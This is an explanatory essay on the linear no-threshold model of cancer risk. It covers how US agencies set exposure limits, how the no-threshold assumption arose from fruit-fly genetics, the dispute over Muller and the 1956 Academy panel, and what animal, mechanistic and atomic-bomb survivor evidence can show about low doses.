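# No-threshold dose-response models and the legal search for a safe level of carcinogens

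## What is a safe dose, and what does it mean to say there is none?

The linear no-threshold model (LNT) is the assumption that, at low doses, the added risk of cancer from radiation or cancer-causing chemicals is proportional to the dose, all the way down to zero. Half the dose brings half the added risk, and only a dose of zero brings none. The idea that no dose is free of risk spread through US regulatory agencies between the late 1950s and the mid-1970s, and it still underlies many of their limits for carcinogens.

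Several US laws require agencies to set exposure limits that are safe, or safe with a margin to spare. These laws are hard to reconcile with LNT, under which any limit above zero leaves some risk. Four agencies have mainly had to deal with this difficulty. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits pollutants in air and water, pesticides and hazardous waste. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates food, drugs, cosmetics and medical devices. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits toxic chemicals in workplaces, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates radioactive substances. *Statutory Authority for Regulating Carcinogens*, an appendix to a 1987 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, lists 21 federal laws that agencies can use against carcinogens. Most of these laws treat carcinogens like any other toxic substance.

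### Dose, response and cancer risk

A dose is the amount of a substance or radiation that a person takes in. A response is its effect on one person's body or on the share of a population that falls ill. For cancer, Wilson (1996), in *Thresholds for Carcinogens*, treats the response as the number of cancers and the dose as the level of exposure. A carcinogen is anything that raises the number of cancers.

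A chemical's cancer classification indicates little about its potency. EPA sorts chemicals into five groups, from "carcinogenic to humans" down to "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". EPA's *Risk Assessment for Carcinogenic Effects* explains that such groups reflect the strength of the evidence that a chemical causes cancer, not how dangerous it is. A possible carcinogen may therefore put more people at greater risk than a proven one.

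The background cancer rate, the rate at which people get cancer without exposure to the chemical in question, is high. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) estimates that 39 of every 100 Americans, or 390,000 in a million, will develop cancer during their lives. This rate can change, since the Society associates 19% of new cases with cigarette smoking alone.

Excess lifetime risk is the added probability that a person gets cancer over a lifetime because of an exposure. If a million people each carry an excess lifetime risk of one in a million, which regulators write as 10^-6, the expected number of cancers among them rises from 390,000 to 390,001, and nobody could identify the extra case.

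For chemicals in air, EPA states this as a unit risk, the added lifetime risk from breathing one microgram per cubic metre all day, every day, for life. In EPA's example, the unit risk is 1.5 × 10^-6, so if a million people breathed the chemical at that concentration for life, EPA would expect no more than 1.5 extra tumours among them. The unit risk is an upper bound, and EPA says the true risk is probably lower but may be higher.

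### Setting a safe dose for an ordinary poison

For harms other than cancer and gene mutation, toxicologists generally assume a threshold, a dose below which the effect does not occur. EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) explains that the body compensates and adapts, and that an organ may have many cells doing the same job, so a poison has to destroy a large number of them before the organ starts to fail. People differ in how much they can tolerate, so EPA defines a population's threshold as the lowest threshold of anyone in it, and regulators generally try to keep exposure below that.

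No one can observe this population threshold directly. Toxicologists instead give several groups of animals different doses, compare each group with animals that received none, and look for the highest dose at which no harmful effect turned up. They then divide:

safe daily dose = highest dose with no observed harm ÷ safety factors

Traditionally there are two factors of 10, one because people may be more sensitive than the test animals and one because some people are more sensitive than others, which multiply to 100. EPA applies another factor of 10 if the study was short, and another if every dose tested did harm, because the calculation then has to start from the lowest harmful dose. The combined factor may be as low as 1 for fluoride's effect on teeth, where there are good data on sensitive people.

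Ethylene glycol, used as antifreeze, damages the kidneys. According to a review by the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, the highest dose that left the kidneys unharmed in one two-year feeding study of rats was 200 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Dividing by 10 to allow for differences between rats and people gives 20, and dividing by 10 again for differences among people gives 2. EPA's *Ethylene Glycol* (2016) gives the same figure of 2 milligrams per kilogram per day, or 140 milligrams a day for an adult who weighs 70 kilograms.

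The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the inputs takes a lot of judgement. Another two-year study put the harmless dose at 100, which would have halved the result, while male mice ate 6,000 a day without any added kidney damage. *Regulations and Advisories*, a draft chapter from the federal Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), divides by the same factor of 100 but starts from malformations in mice. The result is 0.8 milligrams per kilogram per day for exposures of less than a year, which is stricter than EPA's figure for lifetime exposure.

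A finding of no observed harm also depends on the design of the study. A study with few animals can miss a rare effect, and when doses are widely spaced, the true threshold can lie anywhere between two of them. Sometimes a study finds no harmful dose. In the research behind EPA's *Chlorine (CASRN 7782-50-5)* (1994), rats drank chlorinated water for two years, and EPA judged even the highest dose, 14.4 milligrams per kilogram per day in females, to be harmless. EPA still divided that dose by 100 and set its reference dose at 0.1 milligrams per kilogram per day.

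EPA concedes that the original choice of factors of 10, which it traces to a 1954 article, looks "rather arbitrary", though it cites later analyses in support. EPA's staff also replaced "safety factor" with "uncertainty factor" and "acceptable daily intake" with "reference dose", partly because the old terms suggested an absolute safety that experiments had seldom established. A person who stays below the reference dose is unlikely to suffer appreciable harm over a lifetime, but EPA does not promise that nobody will. Even for an ordinary poison, then, the official safe dose is an estimate with a safety margin built in, and a somewhat higher dose is not necessarily harmful.

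### What the curve does at low doses

Dividing a dose by 100 makes sense as a way to get below a threshold. If there is no threshold, the division only reduces the risk. For example, if the dose-response curve, which relates exposure to harm, is a straight line through zero, a hundredth of the dose carries a hundredth of the added risk. Whether the division eliminates the added risk or only reduces it therefore depends on the shape of the curve near zero, where data are scarce.

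Suppose a study finds an excess risk of 1 in 10 at a dose of 100 units, and a regulator wants to know the risk at 1 unit. All the curves below pass through that measured point.

| Curve | What happens as the dose falls | Excess risk at 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Risk falls in proportion to dose | 1 in 1,000 |
| Sublinear (here, risk varies with the square of dose) | Risk falls faster than dose | 1 in 100,000 |
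| Supralinear (here, risk varies with the square root of dose) | Risk falls more slowly than dose | 1 in 100 |
| Threshold (here, at 10 units) | Risk reaches zero before dose does | None |
| Hormetic | Risk drops below the background rate, then returns to it at zero dose | Less than none |

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Radiation Effects at Low Doses* lists all five as shapes that scientists have proposed for radiation and cancer. Its sublinear example is the linear-quadratic curve, which is the sum of a term proportional to the dose and a term proportional to the dose squared. Near zero the squared term is negligible, so the curve is almost a straight line, but a shallower one than a line drawn down from the high doses.

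The last row represents hormesis, the claim that a small dose of something harmful can be beneficial. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, said the word has come to carry a value judgement because it treats the low-dose effect as a benefit to the organism. The Berkeley laboratory acknowledges that at doses comparable to natural background radiation, the range of uncertainty extends down to zero risk, and it does not say which curve is correct.

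The word "threshold" has a looser and a stricter sense. Wilson notes that pharmacologists accept a dose with no discernible effect, which he calls a practical threshold. The dispute over carcinogens is about the stricter sense, a dose at which the added risk is exactly zero. A study that finds no extra cancers is consistent with either kind of threshold, and also with a risk too small for the study to detect.

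### Harm by degree and harm by chance

Radiation protection has a standard way of explaining why cancer might lack a threshold when other injuries have one. Large doses kill cells or stop them working. ICRPaedia's *Effects of Exposure*, from the online reference work of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, explains that such an injury shows only once a critical number of cells in a tissue has suffered serious damage. Hence the threshold. Above it, a larger dose makes the injury worse. Specialists call these deterministic effects, or tissue reactions, and skin burns are an example. The lowest threshold for any of them is about 100 millisieverts in a year, according to *Principles of Radiological Protection*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment. (The sievert is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm; a millisievert is a thousandth of it.)

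Cancer can begin with damage to a single cell. A larger dose makes such damage more likely, but it does not make the resulting cancer more severe. Leukaemia that develops after a small dose, for example, is no milder than leukaemia that develops after a large one. Effects like this, whose probability rises with dose but whose severity does not, are called stochastic because they occur by chance. Assuming that risk is proportional to dose, Japan's Ministry of the Environment puts the added risk of fatal cancer and hereditary harm at about 5% per sievert. That works out at 1 in 200 for a dose of 100 millisieverts and 1 in 20,000 for a dose of 1 millisievert. On this assumption, any dose above zero carries some risk.

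EPA reasons similarly about chemicals. It assumes that a small number of molecular events can change one cell and set off uncontrolled growth, so in theory any exposure to a carcinogen carries a small but nonzero probability of cancer.

Definitions of "stochastic" differ on whether the absence of a threshold is a fact or an assumption. NRC's *Stochastic effects* describes these effects as generally occurring without a threshold, as though this had been observed. ICRPaedia's *Stochastic effect* describes the absence of a threshold as an assumption that radiation experts make for purposes of protection. The ICRPaedia definition is better, because the fact that cancer occurs by chance does not prove that the chance is above zero at every dose.

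### The argument that only zero is safe

The legal duty and the scientific model combine into a short argument:

1. The law requires the agency to set a safe level of exposure.
2. A safe level is one that is free of risk.
3. Every dose of a carcinogen above zero carries some risk.
4. Therefore the only safe level is zero.

Anyone who accepts the first three steps must also accept the fourth, whose consequences are very hard to accept. A limit of zero can amount to a ban on an industrial chemical. It would be absurd for food, because most foods contain tiny amounts of natural carcinogens, and Wilson observes that banning all of these foods would leave nothing to eat.

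Step 2 is an interpretation of the law. Congress wrote something close to it into one statute, the Delaney clause of 1958, which bars FDA from treating a food additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. Elsewhere, "safe" has been interpreted more flexibly. When the Supreme Court struck down an OSHA limit for benzene in 1980, a plurality held that "safe" does not mean risk-free and that a workplace is unsafe only if it poses a significant risk of harm. Wilson similarly views safety in general as a matter of acceptable risk, meaning a risk above zero that people are willing to consider safe.

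Step 3 is a scientific assumption. EPA extrapolates in a straight line when a chemical reacts directly with DNA and, by default, when the evidence is insufficient to establish how a chemical causes cancer. If there is enough evidence of a nonlinear process, it uses another method, which can include a reference dose like the one it sets for antifreeze. Wilson, who began his paper while employed by the chemical company Monsanto, argued that thresholds probably exist for all carcinogens. But he granted that when regulators first chose the no-threshold view, the question could not be settled scientifically, and that their choice was the more protective one.

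Step 3 also requires a weaker assumption than LNT. Any dose-response curve on which the added risk is zero only at zero dose supports it, whether the curve is straight, sublinear or supralinear. Showing that low-dose risks are much smaller than a straight line predicts makes the risk easier to accept but does not refute the step. Refuting it would require showing that there is a threshold, or a range of doses that is beneficial.

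Later sections test both steps. An agency that accepts step 3 and still wants a limit above zero has to give up step 2. Health Canada's *Essentially Negligible Cancer Risk for Contaminated Site Risk Assessment* draws this conclusion, explaining that regulators have to name a level of risk they will tolerate because they assume that any exposure above zero carries some hypothetical risk of cancer.

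## Where did the no-threshold assumption come from?

The no-threshold assumption began in genetics, as a claim about mutations that parents pass on to their children. Over about fifty years, scientists and regulators extended it from fruit flies to people, from inherited mutations to cancer, and from radiation to chemicals. Some evidence supported each extension, but each went beyond what anyone had measured at low doses.

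### Fruit flies and X-rays

In late 1926, the American geneticist Hermann Muller obtained evidence that X-rays cause mutations, according to the Nobel Foundation's biography, *Hermann J. Muller*. He exposed fruit flies to X-rays, mated them and counted the mutations in their offspring, as Gleason recounts in *Hermann Joseph Muller's Study of X-rays as a Mutagen, (1926-1927)*. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Shamoun, Calabrese and colleagues, 2016) puts the doses at 200,000 times the natural background. The experiments established that large doses cause mutations, but they could not show what small doses do.

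Muller's students later tested several doses and found that mutations rose in proportion to dose, though their doses were also very high. The idea that this proportion holds near zero was deduced from physical theory. In 1935 the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and the physicists Karl Zimmer and Max Delbrück proposed that a gene mutates when radiation deposits energy in a small sensitive target inside it, and that one hit is enough. Halving the dose would halve the number of hits without weakening any of them, so the number of mutations would fall in proportion, all the way down to zero.

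Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts and the best-known critic of the history of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, traces the no-threshold assumption to research on disinfectants, in which a single molecular event seemed to kill each bacterium. In *The Emergence of the Dose–Response Concept in Biology and Medicine* (2016), he says that most biologists later rejected this single-event theory, partly because cells differ in how easily they die, but that radiation biologists kept it.

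In the 1940s, the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, supported experiments at lower doses by a group under the geneticist Curt Stern at the University of Rochester. Warren Spencer gave flies between 25 and 4,000 roentgens of X-rays within minutes and found that mutations rose in a straight line with dose. (The roentgen is an old unit of exposure, and 10 roentgens correspond to roughly 100 millisieverts.) Ernst Caspari then gave flies 2.5 roentgens of gamma rays a day for 21 days, and his results were consistent with a threshold.

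Muller received the Nobel Prize in December 1946 for discovering that X-rays produce mutations, according to *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 1946*. That discovery is separate from the shape of the dose-response curve, but in his lecture he also said that there was "no escape from the conclusion that there is no threshold".

### The 1956 report on inherited damage

Ten years later the claim received official backing. The National Academy of Sciences had set up a committee on the biological effects of atomic radiation at a time of public alarm about fallout from bomb tests. The committee's 16-member genetics panel, which included Muller, reported in June 1956 that any dose, however small, can cause some mutations, that the number of mutations is proportional to the total dose to the reproductive organs, and that almost all detectable mutations are harmful. On this view, no rate of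 exposure was safe for future generations.

Most of the evidence came from fruit flies, with some from mice and very little from people. The panel acknowledged this and gave wide ranges. It estimated that a dose of between 5 and 150 roentgens, most likely 30 to 80, would double the natural mutation rate in people. Six members also estimated how many mutations the next generation would inherit if every American received 10 roentgens. Their best guesses clustered around 5 million, and they thought the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

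In one of the founding documents of the no-threshold view, the panel already treated an exposure limit as a tolerable amount of harm. It recommended that the average American receive no more than 10 roentgens from man-made sources between conception and age 30, and called this quota "reasonable (not harmless, mind you, but reasonable)". For comparison, natural background contributed about 4.3 roentgens over 30 years, medical X-rays about 3, and fallout about 0.1. The panel also said that geneticists could not settle the final balance between radiation's harms and the benefits of nuclear technology.

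### From mutations to cancer

The genetics panel's argument concerned sperm and egg cells. Extending it to cancer required the further hypothesis that mutations in other body cells can start a cancer. Edward Lewis, a fruit-fly geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, set out to test this hypothesis on leukaemia. *A Historical Review of Leukemia Risks in Atomic Bomb Survivors* (Preston, 1998) describes excess leukaemia as one of the earliest delayed effects among survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

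Lewis's paper appeared in *Science* in May 1957. He used four groups of people: atomic bomb survivors, patients who had received X-rays for a form of spinal arthritis, infants treated with radiation for an enlarged thymus, and American radiologists. From these he estimated that one rad (about 10 millisieverts here) causes two extra cases of leukaemia a year per million people. He found a linear or approximately linear relation between dose and leukaemia, with no evidence of a threshold.

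Lewis's confidence had grown quickly. In a 1955 memo he had thought a simple straight line unlikely for cancer and had used one only for the sake of discussion. In a 1956 draft he wrote that the data were compatible with a line but "by no means prove the point". The published argument was stronger largely because of the analogy with mutations in flies, where proportionality seemed well established down to 25 roentgens. George Beadle, who headed Lewis's division and had sat on the Academy's panel, wrote that year that the human data were also consistent with a threshold.

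The shape of the curve mattered because fallout gave very small doses to many people. Lewis estimated that a tenth of a rad to each of 170 million Americans would add about 34 cases of leukaemia a year, but if there were a threshold above that dose, it would add none. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the bomb tests, assumed a threshold. The chemist Linus Pauling, who campaigned against the tests, used a draft of Lewis's paper to predict 1,000 deaths from a single British hydrogen bomb.

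Later data on leukaemia fitted a curve better than a single straight line. Little, Weiss and colleagues, in *Risks of leukemia in Japanese atomic bomb survivors*, pooled 383 leukaemias among 283,139 people, including survivors and spinal arthritis patients. When they excluded chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, the curve that fitted best rose with the square of the dose, with a correction for cells killed by high doses. Such a curve is sublinear but still has no threshold.

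The straight line also came partly from research on the ages at which people die of cancer. In 1954 the statistician Peter Armitage and the epidemiologist Richard Doll pointed out that death rates from many cancers rise with roughly the sixth power of age, so that doubling a person's age multiplies the rate by about 64. They suggested that a cell becomes cancerous only after about seven changes in sequence. Regulators later based a formula for low doses on this multistage theory.

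A need for seven changes does not favour a threshold, provided that the changes also happen without the carcinogen. If a chemical speeds up one of them, a small dose adds a small amount to a rate that is already above zero. The chance of completing the sequence depends on all the rates multiplied together, so the added cancer risk is proportional to the dose. If the chemical speeds up several changes, the curve bends upwards at high doses but is still close to straight near zero. However, Armitage and Doll's data were about age, so they do not show that any particular chemical behaves like this. A chemical that affects none of the changes until the dose is large would still have a threshold.

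### From radiation to chemicals

For decades, separate agencies regulated radiation and chemicals under separate laws. *Regulation of Radiological and Chemical Carcinogens* (Overy and Richardson, 1995) describes how the creation of EPA in 1970 brought much of this work together. EPA took over environmental radiation standards from the Atomic Energy Commission and pesticide regulation from the Department of Agriculture. It came to assume a linear relationship with no threshold for radiation and for most chemical carcinogens.

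EPA took the main step toward the no-threshold assumption in its 1976 interim cancer guidelines, which called for numerical estimates of cancer risk. According to a critical history by Shamoun and colleagues, the agency endorsed the one-hit model based on limited human evidence about radiation and about smoking and lung cancer. It also preferred the model because any error was likely to overstate the risk, which suited its job of protecting public health.

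A committee of the National Academy of Sciences addressed the same question for drinking water in 1977. It reasoned that no method existed for establishing a threshold for the long-term effects of toxic substances, which is a weaker claim than saying no threshold exists. Shamoun and colleagues report that the committee recommended the linear model to EPA, which applied it to chloroform in drinking water in 1979. The committee later had doubts because the model did not account for the biology of the animal studies, and it briefly withheld its endorsement. It endorsed the model again in 1983, when EPA was still using it and FDA had also switched to it.

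Risk estimates for chemicals went further beyond the observed data than those for radiation. In 1995 about three dozen chemicals had enough human data to count as known human carcinogens, and Overy and Richardson note that the data showed how risk varied with dose for only several of them. For most of the others, EPA had to extrapolate from animals to people as well as from large doses to small ones. Radiation can reach a cell's DNA directly, whereas the body may break down or excrete a chemical before it gets there. The analogy with radiation was reasonable for chemicals known to damage DNA, but much weaker for the rest.

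### A policy choice under uncertainty

NRC was unusually explicit about its reasons for assuming no threshold when it last overhauled its radiation rules, in 1991, and its 2026 proposal to revise those rules restates them. NRC had observed more cases of certain cancers at high doses and high dose rates, but it was "not firmly established" whether low doses cause cancer at all or, if they do, whether the risk is proportional to dose. It adopted LNT "as a policy matter" because it lacked convincing evidence for a threshold or a full understanding of low doses.

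This reasoning relied on evidence that high doses cause cancer and on the lack of a demonstrated threshold. Those facts alone did not determine who should bear the burden of proof. NRC could have required proof of harm before regulating low doses, but it chose to require convincing evidence of a threshold before exempting them. This choice risked making its licensees spend money on needless precautions, while the opposite choice would have risked extra cancers that no one could tell apart from the rest.

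The International Commission on Radiological Protection similarly describes the model as "not universally accepted as biological truth" but a prudent judgement for public policy (quoted in Wojcik and Zölzer, 2024, *The scientific nature of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model*). Wojcik and Zölzer add that a scientific hypothesis must be testable but need not be proved, and that LNT is testable, at least for particular cancers and dose ranges.

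Critics object that regulators tend to forget the distinction between a policy choice and a scientific finding. In *Epidemiology Without Biology*, Sacks, Meyerson and Siegel (2016) argue that LNT is a policy choice that now "masquerades as a scientific discovery", and that the burden of proof should fall on those who deny a threshold, since organisms have evolved ways to repair damage. Their complaint about language is fair when applied to the NRC's glossary. But the policy was adopted because the question was unsettled, so pointing out that LNT is unproven is not enough to defeat it. Shamoun and colleagues raise a more relevant objection, that the policy may not protect people. They argue that strict limits can push people towards riskier substitutes and use up money they would have spent on their own health.

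### The charge against Muller and the 1956 panel

Calabrese has argued since 2011 that LNT owes its standing to misconduct. In *Muller's Nobel Prize Lecture* (2012), he accuses Muller of knowingly deceiving his audience, citing letters between Muller and Stern. Stern sent Muller the manuscript of Caspari's study on 6 November 1946. Muller replied on 12 November that he had looked it over, that the findings supported a threshold, and that someone should repeat the experiment. A month later, he told his Nobel audience that there was no escape from the conclusion that there was no threshold. In January 1947, he wrote to Stern that he had little to suggest about the manuscript and that a replication seemed imperative.

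The letters show that Muller claimed more certainty in public than his private view of Caspari's work warranted. They do not establish that he meant to deceive, since he may have honestly trusted earlier results over one new, unrepeated experiment. *Confirmation that Hermann Muller was dishonest in his Nobel Prize Lecture* (2023) adds a recollection by the scientist Robert Brent that Stern telephoned Muller before the lecture and advised him to drop a flawed study that supported linearity. Brent published this 69 years after the lecture, so it is weaker evidence than the letters.

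Calabrese also objects to how Stern treated the two Rochester studies. Stern published both in *Genetics*, a journal he edited, within weeks of submission. Caspari's paper included a warning not to accept its result until someone could explain why it differed from Spencer's. Spencer's paper carried no such warning, although Spencer had failed to control the temperature. This looks like a double standard. But the experiments also differed in the type of radiation, the flies' diet, the age of the sperm and above all the dose rate, which was 13,200 times lower in Caspari's, so it is also hard to say that Caspari refuted Spencer. Caspari's result could mean that there is a threshold, that slow exposure does less damage, or that the extra mutations were too few to detect.

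Calabrese accuses the 1956 panel of falsifying the record. He alleges that it left out three estimates of the number of mutations, which made the six it published seem to agree more closely than the members did. He also quotes letters from the following year in which one member told another that they were both willing to "stretch a point when necessary" for the sake of genetics research. In 2015 several critics of LNT asked *Science* to retract its version of the report. If the allegation about the estimates is right, the panel misrepresented how uncertain its numbers were. But the estimates were of how many mutations a given dose would cause, and they already assumed that mutations were proportional to dose, so leaving some out could not have created the evidence for that assumption.

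In 2016 the physicist Jan Beyea replied to Calabrese, denying that the panel had been corrupt and arguing that later Academy committees had reached their own conclusions from data on mice and people, without relying on fruit flies. Beyea also thought US radiation authorities would probably have adopted the linear model in the 1950s even without the panel's report.

The later evidence for LNT does not depend on Muller's fly experiments and has to be judged on its own merits, whatever happened in 1946 and 1956. Wojcik and Zölzer base their defence of LNT on studies of medical patients and on reviews by the United Nations committee on radiation. In 2021 the committee found that the known mechanisms of cancer imply no threshold at least down to about 10 milligrays (10 millisieverts for X-rays). One reason is that a single track of radiation can cause clustered damage to DNA that cells often repair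 wrongly. Studies of people have not demonstrated the inherited damage that worried the 1956 panel, but the international commission still includes it in its risk estimates as a precaution.

The alleged misconduct could still matter if it led later researchers to assume what they should have tested. Sacks and colleagues accuse epidemiologists of assuming a straight line, measuring its slope and then presenting the slope as support for the line. That would be circular, and it is a reason to check how each study fitted its curve. But it is not true of the whole field, since Little and colleagues compared different shapes for leukaemia and preferred a curve. The history matters more for chemicals tested only in animals at high doses, because the straight line for those was partly borrowed from radiation. Even for those chemicals, the comparison with radiation no longer has to rest on what Muller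 or the panel said.

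## Can any study show that a low dose is safe?

A study can show that the risk from a dose is probably below some figure, but no study can show that the risk is zero. The figure depends mostly on how many animals or people the researchers observe, and in every study so far it has been far above the one-in-a-million risks that regulators try to control.

### How much risk a clean result can hide

Suppose a researcher gives a chemical to n animals and none of them develops a tumour. If each animal's true risk is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The researcher can rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a simple rule when n is large:

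95% upper bound on risk ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 50 animals, a common group size in cancer tests, the upper bound is about 6%. A chemical that gave tumours to one animal in 20 would cause no tumours in about one such test in 13. To rule out a risk of one in a million, a researcher would need about three million animals and no tumours in any of them.

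In practice the problem is worse, because some animals develop tumours without the chemical. The researcher then has to compare two groups whose tumour rates both vary by chance, and halving this random error takes four times as many animals. If 10% of untreated animals develop tumours, ruling out an extra risk of one in a million would take roughly 500 billion animals in each group.

Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976), in *Fundamental carcinogenic processes*, considered the best negative experiment that anyone could practically run. Researchers would feed animals a diet made up of about 10% test substance and might conclude that the extra risk was below about 1%. If risk is proportional to dose, this result guarantees a risk below one in a million only when the substance makes up less than about 10 parts per million of the diet, even if the substance is harmless. Crump and colleagues also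 pointed out that regulators would probably ban a food additive that caused cancer in animals, so its manufacturer had a reason to run poor tests that might miss the effect.

### The megamouse experiment

In the 1970s the National Center for Toxicological Research, an FDA laboratory in Arkansas, tried to measure smaller risks by using far more animals. Its scientists used about 24,000 mice to test the effects of eating 2-acetylaminofluorene, a well-studied carcinogen. They called the experiment ED01, after the effective dose that gives tumours to 1% of animals, and it became known as the megamouse study.

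Liver tumours rose almost in proportion to the dose, with no sign of a threshold. Bladder tumours rose very little at the lower doses and then climbed steeply, which is compatible with a threshold but also with a sublinear curve that has none. Since the same chemical produced both patterns in the same mice, even a very good dose-response curve for one kind of tumour is a poor guide to another.

A task force of the Society of Toxicology re-examined the data and rejected the centre's linear extrapolation. It suspected that the scientists had forced a line onto the data, and suggested that low doses might even protect against bladder tumours. Kodell, Gaylor and colleagues (1983), in *Response to the society of toxicology task force re-examination of the ED01*, replied that their procedure did not do this. They also said that the task force's model predicted more bladder tumours in untreated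 mice than actually occurred, an error that could make low doses look protective when they were not. Kodell and colleagues were defending their own study, but others could check this objection against the tumour counts.

They added that a shorter feeding period would have lost most of the information about how tumours varied with dose. A study can therefore find no increase in tumours because it stopped too early, as well as because it used too few animals. Even if a study measures a 1% risk precisely, that risk is 10,000 times larger than one in a million.

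### Adding to a process already under way

Experiments cannot measure the risk at the doses that matter, so the case for a straight dose-response line near zero depends partly on theory. Crump and colleagues showed that if a chemical adds to a process that is already causing cancers, its extra risk at low doses is roughly proportional to dose under almost any model, as it is in Armitage and Doll's multistage theory.

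Let D be the total effective dose driving the process, and let H(D) be the cancer rate at that dose. Other carcinogens and the body's own chemical accidents already contribute a background amount, D₀. A dose d of the new chemical adds βd, where β reflects its potency. The cancer rate is then H(D₀ + βd), and for a small dose

H(D₀ + βd) ≈ H(D₀) + βd × H′(D₀)

Here H′(D₀) is the slope of the curve at the background level. The first term on the right is the cancer rate without the chemical. The second is the extra risk, which is proportional to d.

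For example, suppose that risk varies with the square of the total dose. If there is no background, halving a dose from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the risk to a quarter. If the background is 10 units, a dose of 0.2 raises the squared total from 100 to 104.04, and a dose of 0.1 raises it to 102.01. Because the background has already moved everyone onto a sloping part of the curve, halving the dose reduces the increase from 4.04 to 2.01 and so almost exactly halves the extra risk.

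Crump and colleagues also calculated how inaccurate a straight line could be under multistage models. If an experimental dose doubles the background cancer rate, a line drawn from that point overstates the extra risk at low doses by at most 44%. The error can be much larger for a cancer that is very rare without the chemical. If the experimental dose raises the rate to 101 times the background, the line can overstate the extra risk at low doses nearly 22-fold.

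The argument holds only if the chemical acts through the same process that causes background cancers and the curve is already rising at the background level. If the process has a threshold, the background must exceed it. Crump and colleagues noted, as evidence for a shared process, that cancers caused by carcinogens generally look the same as other cancers, though they granted that this does not prove a common mechanism. They were also mainly discussing agents that permanently alter single cells, and determining whether a given chemical does so requires evidence about that chemical.

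Wilson objects that the argument assumes what it needs to prove, that any added exposure produces some response. This is a fair criticism of anyone who applies the argument to every carcinogen without checking whether each one shares a process with background cancers. But when a chemical does, the critic has to explain why the existing load causes cancer while a small addition to it has no effect.

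The risk analyst Kenneth Bogen raised a different objection, that the slope near zero might be real but far shallower than high-dose data suggest. Crump (2016) agreed in a reply, *Bogen's Critique of Linear-No-Threshold Default Assumptions*, that this was possible in theory but thought it would be rare in practice. Additivity therefore supports the existence of a low-dose risk better than it supports any particular estimate of its size.

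### When people have different thresholds

Even if every person has a threshold, a population may not have one. A population's threshold is that of its most sensitive member, so variation among people eliminates the population's threshold only if some people's thresholds are arbitrarily close to zero.

Variation in people's thresholds does not guarantee a straight line either. Suppose that thresholds range evenly from 0 to 100 units. If everyone who exceeded their threshold got cancer, halving the dose would halve the number of cases. More plausibly, a person's risk is zero at the threshold and rises from there. If it rises in proportion to the excess dose, halving the dose cuts the population's extra risk to a quarter, because half as many people exceed their thresholds, and they exceed them by half as much on average.

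Bogen had used examples like this to argue against the claim that varied thresholds produce a linear response, and Crump outlined a proof that Bogen was right. If every individual's curve is flat at zero dose, so is the average of all the curves. But Crump pointed out that such a population can still have no threshold, and that small changes to the assumptions make its curve linear, such as letting a few people's risk rise in proportion to dose from the start.

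The original 1976 version of the argument combined varied thresholds with additivity. Crump and colleagues assumed that cells have different thresholds and that the background dose falls within the range of those thresholds. Some cells are then always close to their threshold, and the number pushed over it by a small extra dose is roughly proportional to that dose.

In the 2016 reply, Crump made the more general point that any set of dose-response data is consistent with both a threshold and a straight line near zero. One can always put a threshold below the lowest dose tested, or add a slope too shallow for the study to detect. Crump used this against critics who treat flat-looking data as proof of a threshold, but it applies equally to anyone who treats a good linear fit as proof that there is none.

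### DNA repair and adaptive responses

Critics of LNT often answer these arguments by pointing out that cells repair damage. Wilson cites research suggesting that each cell repairs about 10,000 DNA defects a day. He compares the body to a house with a thermostat, which stays at a steady temperature until the weather is too cold for the heater to keep up. Wilson argues that cell division and DNA repair are controlled in a similar way, so small disturbances have no effect.

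The comparison is fairly convincing for chemicals that cause cancer only by making cells divide faster. It is weaker for chemicals and radiation that damage DNA because, as Wilson acknowledges, scientists do not understand well how the body controls repair. Efficient repair does not by itself create a threshold. If cells correctly repair 99.9% of the damage at every dose, one defect in a thousand remains, so halving the dose halves the number of remaining defects. If repair works better at low doses than at high ones, the curve is sublinear. There is a threshold only if, below some dose, repair removes all of the added damage.

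Some critics go further and argue that small doses strengthen the body's defences. *Low-Dose radiation risk in medicine* (Jafarian-Dehkordi and Hoeschen, 2025) describes experiments in which a small dose of radiation, such as 50 milligrays (mGy), made cells less vulnerable to a larger dose later. (The gray measures absorbed energy; for X-rays, a milligray corresponds to a millisievert.) Other experiments found no protection or even slight harm, and any protection was usually short-lived.

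Khan and Wang (2022), in *Advances in the Current Understanding of How Low-Dose Radiation Affects the Cell Cycle*, are more sympathetic to this view and cite experiments in which low doses reduced spontaneous cancers. But they accept that the effect is not universal and that most studies of human populations show no threshold. An adaptive response also would not by itself show that a low dose is safe. A small dose could protect cells against a later large one while doing some damage itself, and someone who never receives the large dose would get only the damage. Wojcik and Zölzer report that the United Nations radiation committee reviewed adaptive responses in 1994 and found no evidence that their benefits to the organism outweigh the harm from radiation.

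### The atomic-bomb survivors

Studies of people avoid the uncertain step from animals to humans, and the best of them concern radiation, because researchers can estimate each person's dose. The longest-running is the Life Span Study of survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025) puts its size at 120,321 people, including a comparison group who were outside the cities when the bombs fell. About 80% of the whole group received less than 100 mGy, and 2% received 1,000 mGy or more. Researchers estimated the doses from each person's location, shielding and posture. They have lost track of only 0.07% of the group.

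Solid cancers, which exclude leukaemia and other cancers of the blood and lymph system, have generally risen in proportion to dose. This relationship is clear down to about 100 mGy, but the lowest dose with a statistically significant increase varies between analyses. *Comparing dose response of cancer incidence in Sweden* summarises several of them. An early one found a significant increase in new solid cancers below 100 millisieverts. A later one found it for women between 125 and 175 mGy, while the increases for men below 300 mGy were not significant. Dividing the survivors by sex and into narrow dose groups leaves fewer cancers in each group, so a non-significant result is weak evidence of safety.

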